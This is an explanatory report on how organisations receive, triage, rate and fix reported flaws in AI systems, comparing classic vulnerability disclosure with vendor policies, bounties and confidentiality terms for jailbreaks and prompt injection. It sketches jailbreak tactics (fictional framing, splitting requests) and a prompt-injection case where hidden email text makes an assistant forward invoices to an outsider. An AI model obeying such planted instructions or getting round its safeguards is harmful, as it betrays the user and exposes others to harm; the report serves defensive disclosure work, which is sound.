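# Acting on reported flaws in AI systems: fix ownership, triage and staffing

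## What is a flaw in an AI system, and how are ordinary software vulnerabilities handled?

Handling a reported flaw in an AI system begins when someone tells an organisation that they have made its AI product misbehave. It ends when the organisation has repaired the product, or when someone with the authority to accept the risk has done so. The organisation may be a model provider, which trained the model, or a deployer, which built somebody else's model into a product or runs it for users. Either way, its staff have to check the report, judge how serious the flaw is, find someone who can fix it, and test the fix.

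Software companies have acted on reports of ordinary bugs for decades. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988, and *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) sets out what the center's staff have learned. Much of the vocabulary and much of the procedure for handling AI flaws come from that work.

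### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

*Flaw* is the broadest of the terms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a common reporting form, defines flaws as any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of written or unwritten policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. Something can be a flaw even if nobody was harmed or intended harm. The definition is close to that of a *vulnerability* in software security, which CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines as a condition or behaviour that allows the violation of a security policy. Because flaws can involve other kinds of policy too, they include many problems, such as bad medical advice, that a software security team would not normally have treated as its responsibility.

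Suppose a pharmacy puts a chatbot on its website. If the chatbot recommends a double dose to anyone who claims to be a doctor, it has a flaw. If a customer can get it to read out another customer's prescriptions, the flaw is also a vulnerability. If the chatbot mixes up two medicines with similar names, but nobody has yet taken the wrong one, that is a *hazard*, a set of conditions that may lead to harm even without an attacker. If a customer then takes the wrong one and falls ill, that is an *incident*, an event in which a flaw has led to harm, loss or a policy violation.

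Hazards and vulnerabilities are less distinct than the pharmacy example suggests. Longpre and colleagues define both as conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference they draw is that safety engineers use the word "hazard" and security professionals use "vulnerability". They also note that AI developers often keep two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, so the choice of word can determine which address a report goes to.

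A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Providers train models to refuse some requests, such as for help with making a nerve agent, and may add classifiers, which are separate models that inspect requests or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. To get past these safeguards, a user might disguise the request as a scene in a novel or break it into pieces that each seem harmless. A *universal jailbreak* works across a wide range of harmful requests rather than for a single question.

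In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf, and the user is usually the victim. For example, a manager asks an assistant to summarise her inbox. One of the emails contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward recent invoices to an outside address, and the assistant forwards them. This works because a language model receives the manager's request and the email as one sequence of text and cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read. The manager did nothing unusual and may never find out. Companies disagree about which jailbreaks and prompt injections count as reportable flaws.

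### Who handles an ordinary vulnerability

In conventional software, the vendor, which is the organisation that makes or maintains the product, does most of the work of handling a vulnerability. Larger vendors usually have a product security incident response team, or PSIRT. According to CERT/CC, a PSIRT receives reports from outside and coordinates the response across the vendor's internal departments. The engineers who maintain the code normally write the fix.

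Reports reach the PSIRT through a vulnerability disclosure programme, which publishes a reporting channel and rules but does not pay finders. A programme that pays for valid reports is called a bug bounty. Some vendors run their own, and others hire a company such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. Both kinds of programme normally use coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected vendors first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. CERT/CC defends this delay, arguing that publicising a flaw without a remedy can give attackers the advantage. However, someone else may find the same bug during the delay.

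Two international standards describe how vendors should handle vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC 29147, ISO's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), covers receiving reports and publishing remedies. ISO/IEC 30111, ISO's *Information technology* (2019), covers the work in between. Its phases are preparation, receipt, verification, remediation development, release and post-release, and it has separate clauses on the PSIRT, the business division that owns the product, customer support, public relations and legal advice. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre offers a shorter starting point for organisations with no process, NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*. The newest official advice is CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security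 Agency wrote with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK.

### One bug, from report to advisory

Suppose a company sells invoicing software that small firms install on their own servers. In version 4.2, when a customer logs in and opens an invoice, the web address ends with the invoice number. The server checks that the customer has logged in but not that the invoice belongs to them, so anyone with an account can change 1041 to 1042 and read another customer's invoice. A researcher notices this while using two test accounts of her own.

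She first has to find out whom to tell. NCSC recommends that every website have a small text file, security.txt, in a standard location, with a contact, a link to the disclosure policy and an expiry date. The file leads her to a web form. In NCSC's model, she must name the affected asset, describe the vulnerability and give the steps to reproduce it. The report gets a reference number, and someone on the PSIRT acknowledges it. CISA and its partners suggest acknowledging reports within a set time, such as two to three business days, while NCSC's sample policy promises a response within five working days and aims to complete triage within ten. Triage means checking a report, removing duplicates, judging severity and sending it to the right team. The joint guidance also advises vendors to keep this channel separate from ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook a report or accidentally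 disclose its contents.

An analyst then checks whether the claim is true. According to CERT/CC's *Report Validation*, the analyst must decide whether the report is in scope, whether it is credible and valid, and what priority it should have. Analysts should presume that a report is credible and look for reasons to disqualify it, because a little extra work on a bad report is better than rejecting a good one. Checking the invoice report takes a few minutes. The analyst installs version 4.2, creates two accounts, changes the number and sees the wrong invoice. If that had failed, she would have sent the researcher details of what she had tried, and she might also have closed the report. PlaxidityX's *ISO/IEC 30111:2013 Information Technology*, a summary of the standard's previous edition, lists the grounds for closing a report: nobody can reproduce the bug, it duplicates another report, the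 product is obsolete, the bug has no bearing on security, or it belongs to a third party.

The next step is a severity rating, commonly from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts answers about a bug into a number from 0 to 10. Under version 3.1, the invoice bug would score 6.5 because the attack works over the internet, is easy, needs an ordinary account but no action by the victim, and exposes confidential data on a serious scale without altering data or taking the service down. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, those from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and those of 9.0 or above are critical. The base score would be the same whether the invoices were for furniture or psychiatric treatment. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), warns that CVSS does not measure risk. CVSS includes further metrics that a company can set to suit its own circumstances,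 but NVD supplies only the base assessment, so each company has to do the rest.

The bug now needs a fix owner, the named person or team responsible for it until the vendor remediates it or formally accepts the risk. NCSC's one instruction on this is to pass the report to someone responsible for the affected product or service, and to talk to the third party if one manages it. That is probably enough for invoicing software, because a team already maintains the invoice page and its manager already decides what the team works on. Still, CISA and its partners advise vendors to review any difficulty in finding the right development team and to define in advance how an urgent report reaches senior executives.

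CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* describes repair as isolating the vulnerability in the code, changing the code to eliminate it, testing the change, then packaging and distributing the new version. The developer finds the line that fetches an invoice and adds a condition that the invoice must belong to the account requesting it. A report often describes only one way of reaching the faulty code, so she looks for others and finds that the PDF download has the same gap. If the repair will take weeks, the vendor can tell its customers to switch off online viewing in the meantime. This is a mitigation, which makes the vulnerability harder to exploit or less harmful without removing it. CERT/CC reserves the word *remediation* for removing the vulnerability altogether. For AI systems, the word also has to cover reducing a flaw's risk to a level that a named person accepts.

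Before releasing the fix, the developers repeat the original attack and confirm that the server rejects it. Both CISA and NCSC encourage vendors to share the fix with the researcher so that she can test it too.

Then the vendor publishes version 4.3, together with an advisory and a CVE identifier. CVE is the public system of identifiers for known software vulnerabilities, which lets the vendor, researcher and customers be sure they are discussing the same bug. The organisations that assign the identifiers, many of them vendors, also decide how many vulnerabilities a report contains. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), they should consider whether the faults are "independently fixable". The program's older *CVE Counting Rules* defines this as meaning that a programmer could write a code fix for one fault alone. By that test, the invoice page and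 the PDF download might well get separate identifiers.

The advisory gives the identifier, the affected versions, the root cause, the severity score, any evidence that attackers have used the bug, and the remedy. Some vendors would rather fix a bug without mentioning it in the release notes. CISA and its partners advise against this because customers are far less likely to install such a fix. The vendor in this example cannot update its customers' servers itself, so each small firm's invoices remain open to anyone with an account until the firm installs version 4.3.

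### What the procedure takes for granted

The invoice bug went through smoothly because four things were true of it.

The fault was reproducible. The same request returned the wrong invoice every time, so one test showed whether the report was true, and repeating it showed whether the fix worked. The fault was also in an identifiable version. The analyst could install 4.2 and know she was testing the same software as the researcher, and a customer could tell from the version number whether to act. CERT/CC considers a report less credible if it is vague about the affected products or versions.

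One vendor had the code, so the organisation that received the report could also change the software. The patch in version 4.3 removed the fault, so the trick no longer works on updated servers, even for people who know it.

Some bugs in conventional software are harder to handle than the invoice bug. Some appear only when two operations happen to coincide, and an analyst may try for days without seeing one. A vendor may trace a bug to a library that another company wrote, and then, as CERT/CC describes, the two have to coordinate their fixes. Repairing an embedded device can mean physically replacing the hardware. Security teams treat these cases as complications and have procedures for many of them, but the standard sequence of steps still suits the invoice bug best.

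### Flaws in AI systems, and flaws that AI finds

An AI tool reading the invoicing company's source code might well find the missing check. That would be an ordinary vulnerability, with a version, a vendor and a patch, and the PSIRT would handle it like any other. The difficulty is how many such findings there are and how fast they arrive. CPO Magazine's coverage of the 2026 joint guidance described organisations grappling with the prospect of attackers using AI to discover vulnerabilities at "machine speed", and looking at major overhauls of how they report and repair them. This affects how many reports a triage team can get through, but not how anyone repairs a model.

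AI products also contain plenty of ordinary software. The pharmacy's chatbot runs on a web server with a login page, and a missing access check there can be fixed with the same few lines of code as the one in the invoicing program. CERT/CC notes that AI systems can have all the traditional problems of software, as well as problems that arise from training algorithms, training data, the models themselves and how people deploy and use them.

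All four assumptions are weaker for those additional problems. A model may refuse a prompt nine times and comply on the tenth, so reproducibility is a matter of degree. The affected version is also harder to identify. Longpre and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Claude comes in several model families, versions and modes, and reaches users through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products, yet most reporting forms collect only the model's name. A fix may make a jailbreak rarer without eliminating it. Under the CVE Program's existing rules, the ability to get past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not ordinarily count as a vulnerability, and a classifier that screens for harmful requests seems to be such a technique.

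CERT/CC ran into trouble with the assumption that a single vendor holds the code. It had published a note warning that machine-learning systems that sort inputs into categories are vulnerable to deliberately misleading inputs if they were trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network in many small steps. Normally, CERT/CC would then have contacted the vendor. But the researchers who described gradient descent had not deployed anything, and there was no easy way to tell which products used it or who had built them. CERT/CC concluded that the usual arrangement, in which the vendor is best placed to make the fix, may not suit at least some problems in AI systems.

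## Which reports about AI systems do companies accept, and by what channels?

Almost any company with a published policy on AI flaws will accept a report from a customer who got a pharmacy's chatbot to reveal someone else's prescriptions. But the security team's rules may well exclude a report that the chatbot recommended a double dose, and the customer may then have only a feedback button or an email address to use.

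### What vendors' policies cover

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors from nine product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm. For each vendor, they looked for a security.txt file, searched the main bounty platforms and the web, and checked the company's own site. The sample includes OpenAI, Google and many smaller makers of coding assistants and data-science tools. It excludes firms that only install a chatbot on their website, such as the pharmacy. The researchers warn that their results may not hold for smaller vendors that put off-the-shelf AI into simpler products. A preliminary look suggests that those vendors have not yet begun to address AI flaws in their policies.

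The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 of the 264 vendors (36%). Another 21 gave only a contact address, about 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme, and 40% ran a bug bounty. The researchers may have missed some channels, but they point out that anyone with a flaw to report would have trouble finding those too. Only 8% of model providers lacked a channel, compared with 68% of the vendors of data-science and machine-learning platforms.

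Just 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies. Piao and colleagues went through those policies and counted how often vendors listed each type of flaw as in or out of scope. Some of their counts were:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Actions the user has no authority to take | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
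| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

The samples are small because most of the 48 policies do not mention most types of flaw. The acceptance rate for jailbreaks, for example, is based on eleven companies, three of which accept them. The pattern is still fairly clear. Vendors accept reports that a security rule was broken, such as when one customer can read another's data, and they often refuse reports that the model wrote something objectionable. Prompt injection falls in between because it can lead to either.

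Few vendors accept reports of the kinds of flaws that most often reach the news. Piao and colleagues matched the vendors to 319 events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these events, but only about 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The database probably overstates the share of these problems because it relies heavily on press coverage and misses flaws that companies fix quietly, such as data leaks.

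The researchers sorted the vendors into three profiles. They called 46 *proactive*, because these vendors explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, invited such reports and gave definitions, examples or testing guides. Another 29, such as Amazon and Apple, added AI products or flaws to their existing lists with little explanation. The remaining eight, OpenAI among them at the time, sent AI problems to an unpaid channel outside the main programme. A further 115 vendors were *silent*: people could report flaws to them, but they had not updated their policies for AI. The other 103 were *restrictive*. These are the 96 with no channel, plus seven that expressly refused AI reports. (The figures do not quite square with the 48 policies that mention AI.)

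A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no AI terms in its policy but patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code on a user's machine. Of the vendors whose policies don't mention AI, 49 receive reports through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose forms include AI categories. A researcher can therefore report a prompt injection to one of these companies without knowing whether it wants the report.

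Of the vendors whose policies mention AI, 65% commit to a response time, compared with 31% of other vendors. The commitments range from "within 90 days" to "as soon as possible", much looser than the two or three business days that CISA and its partners suggest. The gap may have little to do with AI, since vendors that mention it tend to have fuller policies in general. They are also much more likely to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. The policies don't show how quickly vendors actually reply or fix flaws.

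### Why vendors exclude some flaws

The most common reason vendors gave, cited by eight, was that a flaw had no demonstrable impact. Seven said the supposed attack was expected behaviour for a language model. Five objected that the behaviour could not be reproduced reliably, four accepted the risk as low, and two, including OpenAI, said they could not patch the problem directly. The objections about reproducing and patching follow from the assumptions that made the invoice bug easy to handle, namely that a fault can be reproduced and has a single fix. A programme that pays for such faults has no obvious way to price a behaviour that appears some of the time and that retraining may make rarer without eliminating.

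Google gave Piao and colleagues another argument from its published rules, that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session". This is reasonable when a user gets a chatbot to swear at him, but much weaker when the user obtains instructions for a weapon, because that puts people outside the session at risk. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, an earlier set of terms, partly met this objection by excluding harmful uses that other tools already make possible, including harmful answers already available online, but the objection still applies when the model supplies something new.

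OpenAI's stated reason in 2025 was that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". That explains why a company might not pay a bounty for each issue, but it is not a reason to turn reports away, and most of the large developers do provide another channel for them.

### What reporting forms ask for

A company that accepts a report still needs enough detail to act on it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, including public incident databases, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and the systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, nine of whom worked for AI developers.

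The information requested varies widely between systems. OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the AI incident form of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has 53. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Eight have some process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect them. Someone whose jailbreak works on four companies' models therefore has to find and complete four forms. Many of the AI researchers consulted did not know that the forms existed.

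Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which model and exact version the user had, how the user accessed it, and where the user was. An engineer who tests the wrong version or access route may not reproduce the problem, and location matters because laws differ. Most forms leave everything beyond the model's name to a free-text box, if they ask for it at all. Recipients also said they prioritize a report differently if the flaw is already public or soon will be, but only CERT/CC and Google asked about this.

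The FLARE-AI form shows people only the questions that apply to them, to try to satisfy both reporters, who wanted short forms, and recipients, who wanted long ones. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the process ends and the reporter is sent to specialist authorities, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions follow. The reporter then identifies the affected product and version, and can add the location, the steps to reproduce the behaviour, any plans to publish, and a session identifier that lets the developer find the conversation in its logs. Six fields are compulsory, and the full version has up to 30. The reporter ends up with a machine-readable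 file to keep or send to several developers, coordinators and databases at once.

The form's fields can miss important details. In the example that Longpre and colleagues print, the affected system is "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)", which covers three access routes. A developer learns only from the free-text description that the attack uses the API. After security researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had found, the designers corrected confusing terms and added missing "unknown" options. The designers have not yet measured whether the form speeds up triage.

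### Security channels at the main developers

Piao and colleagues studied policies up to August 2025, and several large developers have since changed theirs. The main distinction between what is accepted and what is not has changed little. Security channels accept reports of attacks on a company's systems or on other users, including attacks that work by manipulating a model, but mostly do not accept reports of jailbreaks.

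OpenAI (2026) came closest to redrawing it. In March it added a public Safety Bug Bounty to its existing security bounty, for AI problems that pose a real risk but don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. The new programme covers prompt injections that make a victim's agent (a product that takes actions for the user) do something harmful or leak the user's information. It also covers other harmful actions by agents, if the harm is plausible and material, and models that reveal proprietary information about their reasoning. The two bounty teams triage reports together and may move them between programmes, so a report submitted to the wrong one should not be lost.

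A prompt injection must succeed at least 50% of the time to qualify. The rule gives triage staff a clear threshold to test against, but it excludes an injection that succeeds once in ten attempts, which would be enough for an attacker who can send a thousand emails.

Google announced a separate AI bounty in October 2025 in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). Prompt injections are out of scope only if they affect nothing but the model's output, although SecurityWeek reports that all of them are excluded, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues. Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists attacks that extract a victim's data or persistently manipulate the victim's AI environment as eligible, whatever the technique. An older version of the rules, quoted in Dark Reading's *Establishing reward criteria for reporting bugs in AI products*,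 similarly included an injection that the victim could not see and that changed the victim's account, but excluded a jailbreak in the user's own session. A single panel now reviews security and abuse reports and pays the higher of the two possible rewards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

Anthropic's public bounty covers infrastructure and code. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in May 2026, this includes ways of getting Claude Code, its programming agent, to run commands without the user's permission. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and asks researchers to agree the timing of publication. On the day it adopted the policy, Anthropic closed its separate unpaid disclosure programme and directed new reports to the paid one (Anthropic,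 2026).

Microsoft was among the most welcoming vendors in the 2025 study. It had changed its AI terms more often than any other company and published a separate severity table for AI flaws. Its subsidiary GitHub is stricter about prompt injection. A researcher who shows that hidden text can influence the output of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, earns nothing without also demonstrating a security consequence, such as exposing another customer's data. GitHub also tells researchers to report flaws in some Copilot features to Microsoft, which maintains them, though someone using Copilot inside an editor probably wouldn't know which company maintains a given feature.

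According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks and other problems with model content from their security programmes. Such programmes are meant for reports of conventional security problems like stolen company data, access to other people's accounts and faulty authentication.

### Channels for jailbreaks and harmful content

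Jailbreaks and harmful output go elsewhere, and where depends on the developer and on the subject.

Anthropic accepts reports through at least four routes. In 2024 it began paying for universal jailbreaks through an invitation-only programme on HackerOne, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). The current version takes applications all year and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed information about biological threats, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Accepted participants get free access to the model and a set of harmful questions that the jailbreak must get it to answer. Anthropic grades the answers against an internal rubric. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that an earlier round was limited to invited participants so that staff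 could give timely feedback.

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered people outside that programme a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks on biological threats. Other jailbreaks can be reported by email, though Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated February 2025, and its May 2026 bounty policy give different addresses. The newest channel, on HackerOne, is for jailbreaks that unlock dangerous cybersecurity help from the Claude Fable 5 model. Anthropic opened it alongside a draft scale for rating their severity.

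OpenAI runs occasional private bounties for particular kinds of harm, such as biological risk, and invites researchers to apply when one opens. It also has a general form for ordinary users and developers to report content. Google directs people to the reporting buttons inside its products. SpaceXAI gives an email address for model issues. Researchers can also report to a third party such as 0DIN, a bounty run by Mozilla. 0DIN pays $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak and accepts reports on models from several companies, including Amazon and Anthropic.

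Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, tried Google's buttons as a way to report a serious jailbreak. They could mark a response with a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or complain that it was unlawful in their country. Neither option let them explain the method rather than the particular answer it had produced. They got no acknowledgement of the thumbs-down, and the legal form carried a warning that Google might take no action. Reporting inside the product presumably lets Google see which model and conversation a complaint concerns, which most forms fail to establish, but for a universal jailbreak the company needs to know the method.

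Google has defended this arrangement by arguing that a bounty is the wrong format for content problems, since solving them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, saying that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both claims could be true, because a developer may be able to block one class quickly and still need years to make a model that resists the next. If so, Google has a reason not to pay for every jailbreak but little reason not to have a channel for reporting them, since a quick block depends on someone sending in examples.

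### Confidentiality agreements and unanswered reports

Researchers admitted to a jailbreak bounty have to accept restrictions that ordinary coordinated disclosure does not impose. Participants in Anthropic's programme sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need express permission to disclose any jailbreak (even one that Anthropic has already fixed), the test questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models or the names of other participants. OpenAI's terms for its biological-risk bounty, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, cover "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

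Some secrecy is easy to justify, because publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous before the developer has dealt with it, and the test questions themselves list things nobody should help with. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but object that the agreements have no end date and leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a government or another developer whose model has the same weakness. In traditional coordinated disclosure of software bugs, the finder stayed publicly silent for a few months but could still tell other affected parties privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the prompts and harmful outputs secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period.

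Anthropic's terms elsewhere are much closer to that norm. Its security bounty leaves researchers free to report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations, and Anthropic says it will "never attempt to restrict such disclosures". The Fable 5 programme for cyber jailbreaks pays nothing, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave it is open to anyone, requires no non-disclosure agreement, and lets researchers publish at an agreed time and report to other vendors. They attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities shortly before. Anthropic may also consider biological information more dangerous to circulate. Still, the cyber programme is evidence that a developer can accept reports of serious jailbreaks without requiring permanent silence.

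The two critics also argue that a researcher who is outside the bounties, or unwilling to sign, has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This overstates the problem at Anthropic, which has had a public form for biological jailbreaks and an email address for the rest. But outsiders who use them have no clear commitment about what happens next, because Anthropic's promise to acknowledge reports within three days appears in the terms of a programme that excludes jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that they often had to contact people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention. Gleave knows many such people because FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release. Even so, he reports that developers dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables and do not promise to act.

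Barton-Cooper's experience with SpaceXAI was worse. In October 2025 he sent a universal jailbreak to the company's address for model issues. He attached screenshots of several seriously harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is his own account of a single report, so it cannot show how the company handles other reports or whether anyone there read this one. By the standards of ordinary vulnerability handling, the company still failed at the first step, when a member of staff should have acknowledged the report and told him whether the company could reproduce the problem.

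Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silences. If a developer records a dangerous flaw, an injured person's lawyers could later use the record to prove negligence, and legal scholars warned in 2024 that this might discourage companies from keeping such records. The motive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no evidence that it explains what happened at SpaceXAI. The result would have been the same if nobody had been assigned to read the inbox.

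## How is a report checked, and how is its severity decided?

A triage analyst who receives a report about an AI system first has to find out whether the claim is true. Suppose a company sells an email assistant built on another company's model. A researcher reports that she sent a test account an email containing an instruction in white text, and that in three of five attempts the assistant forwarded recent invoices to an outside address. The analyst has to save the evidence, reproduce the behaviour, estimate how often it happens, look for duplicates and variants, try the attack on other models, rate its severity and assign it to a team.

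### Saving the evidence and reproducing the behaviour

Evidence about an AI system can become useless within days. Anyone can install version 4.2 of the invoicing software a year later and see the bug, but most consumer AI models run on the vendor's servers. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that users cannot easily tell which version they have. Once the vendor has changed the model, nobody outside the company can reproduce the problem. Continuous retraining can also make the behaviour vary from day to day. So the analyst begins by saving the full conversation, the time, the model version, the settings and the email in its original form, because a screenshot would not show the white text.

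She also needs material that the researcher never saw. Along with the email, the model received the company's standing instructions, a list of the tools it could use and perhaps notes from earlier conversations. Any of these may have affected whether it followed the hidden text. If the company logs only the assistant's final answers, or deletes conversations after a month, she has to guess what else the model received. A model provider that receives the same report has even less information, because the deployer wrote the instructions and ran the tools.

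She then sends the same email to the same version with the same settings. A language model writes its answer a piece at a time and usually picks each piece partly at random from likely candidates, so it may refuse in one conversation and comply in the next. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. Lowering it to zero would make her results more consistent, but she would no longer be testing the product customers use.

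This makes a failed attempt much weaker evidence than it was for the invoice bug. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an attack that works one time in ten, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time. The analyst would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, or 299 if it works one time in a hundred. An analyst who closes a report as "could not reproduce" after three failed tries has learned very little about whether the attack works.

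Estimating the success rate takes even more attempts. If the injection works in 11 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 74%, so the analyst can't yet tell whether it would meet the 50% threshold in OpenAI's safety bounty. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side takes about 400 attempts. A script can run them overnight and count successes by checking whether an invoice left the account. Successful jailbreaks are harder to count, because someone with expertise in chemistry, say, may have to read the answers to judge how many would help a person make a weapon.

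A low success rate per attempt is reassuring only if something stops the attacker from trying again. A jailbreak that works 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

### Duplicates, variants and other models

Two reports about the invoicing software are duplicates if they describe the same missing check. A model has no equivalent line of code, so duplicates are harder to identify. If one researcher hides an instruction in white text, another puts it in an image caption and a third writes it in French, they may have found one weakness or three. The CVE Program's test is whether one fault can be fixed without fixing the others, which is hard to judge before anyone has attempted a fix. If a new classifier catches the white text but misses the caption, the company has two problems to manage. Until a fix has been tried, the analyst would do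 well to group the reports by technique but keep every example, because the first fix may not stop an apparent duplicate.

She can look for variants herself by changing one thing at a time. She might move the instruction into an attachment, translate it, or ask the assistant to delete messages rather than forward them. These tests show which parts of the attack matter and how much harm it could do. She would try a jailbreak on a range of harmful requests to see whether it is universal.

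Testers should also try the attack on other models, because other vendors may need a warning and the comparison may change the severity rating. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an analysis in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes a case where this comparison was contentious. Amazon researchers had reportedly got Claude Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them, which led to the model's brief suspension. In its own tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstrations. Anthropic regarded the bypass as a borderline case involving routine defensive work. If its tests were right, the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, though the safeguard had still failed.

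### When is a wrong answer a flaw?

A reproducible answer isn't necessarily a flaw, because vendors expect their models to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. The vendor learns almost nothing from a report that it missed one email, and even thousands of missed emails might only prompt the vendor to update the training data. A report describing an easy way to get any email past the filter is much more useful. But some outputs are so unacceptable that one occurrence is enough to count as a flaw.

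They propose deciding the cases in between through Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a process that compares a model's behaviour with its documentation. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design, a narrower definition than Longpre and colleagues use. The vendor would publish an extended *model card*, a document describing the model, with a mission statement, precise performance measures and a list of known problems that the vendor does not plan to fix or cannot fix within the next year.

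In one example, a program that detects malicious software has a stated false negative rate of 0.1 for each customer with more than 100 devices. This means it may miss up to a tenth of malicious files and still perform as described, so a customer who reports one missed file has found an expected error. But a customer with 500 devices whose program misses a third of malicious files has a valid report, as long as the files are a fair sample.

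The sampling condition matters because reporters tend to collect failures. Someone who believes that an image generator is biased may send fifty bad pictures and leave out a thousand unremarkable ones. But a vendor can also misuse this argument to dismiss a valid report, by making a claim about overall performance that outsiders can't check.

The process therefore has three stages. In triage, the vendor checks that the submitted inputs and outputs support the claim, and rejects the report on technical grounds if they do not. In review, the vendor decides whether the behaviour is within scope and contrary to the stated intent. It can also ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds. If the vendor rejects the report for any reason, the submitter can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can request the vendor's data, including confidential data that the submitter may not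 see, and can recognise the flaw over the vendor's objection. That recognition is supposed to start the mitigation process.

Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the usual CVE arrangement, in which vendors often assign identifiers for their own products. It has some precedents, though. MITRE handles disputes over CVE identifiers, and Bugcrowd and HackerOne let researchers contest decisions. Cattell and colleagues assume that the panel will have little work because vendors and submitters will settle most cases between themselves.

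A more basic problem is that the vendor writes the document against which the panel judges it, so a vendor could avoid many reports by promising very little. The proposal's remedy is a "common use" clause, which would bring a use into scope once enough people had adopted it, even if the vendor had not planned for it. For example, if a company describes its chatbot as a writing aid but a large share of its users ask about medicines, the panel could consider how common and severe the harm was, consult the vendor about technical constraints, and recommend a change to the card, an interim mitigation or public disclosure. The proposal does not set the threshold for common use or provide a way to make an unwilling vendor take part.

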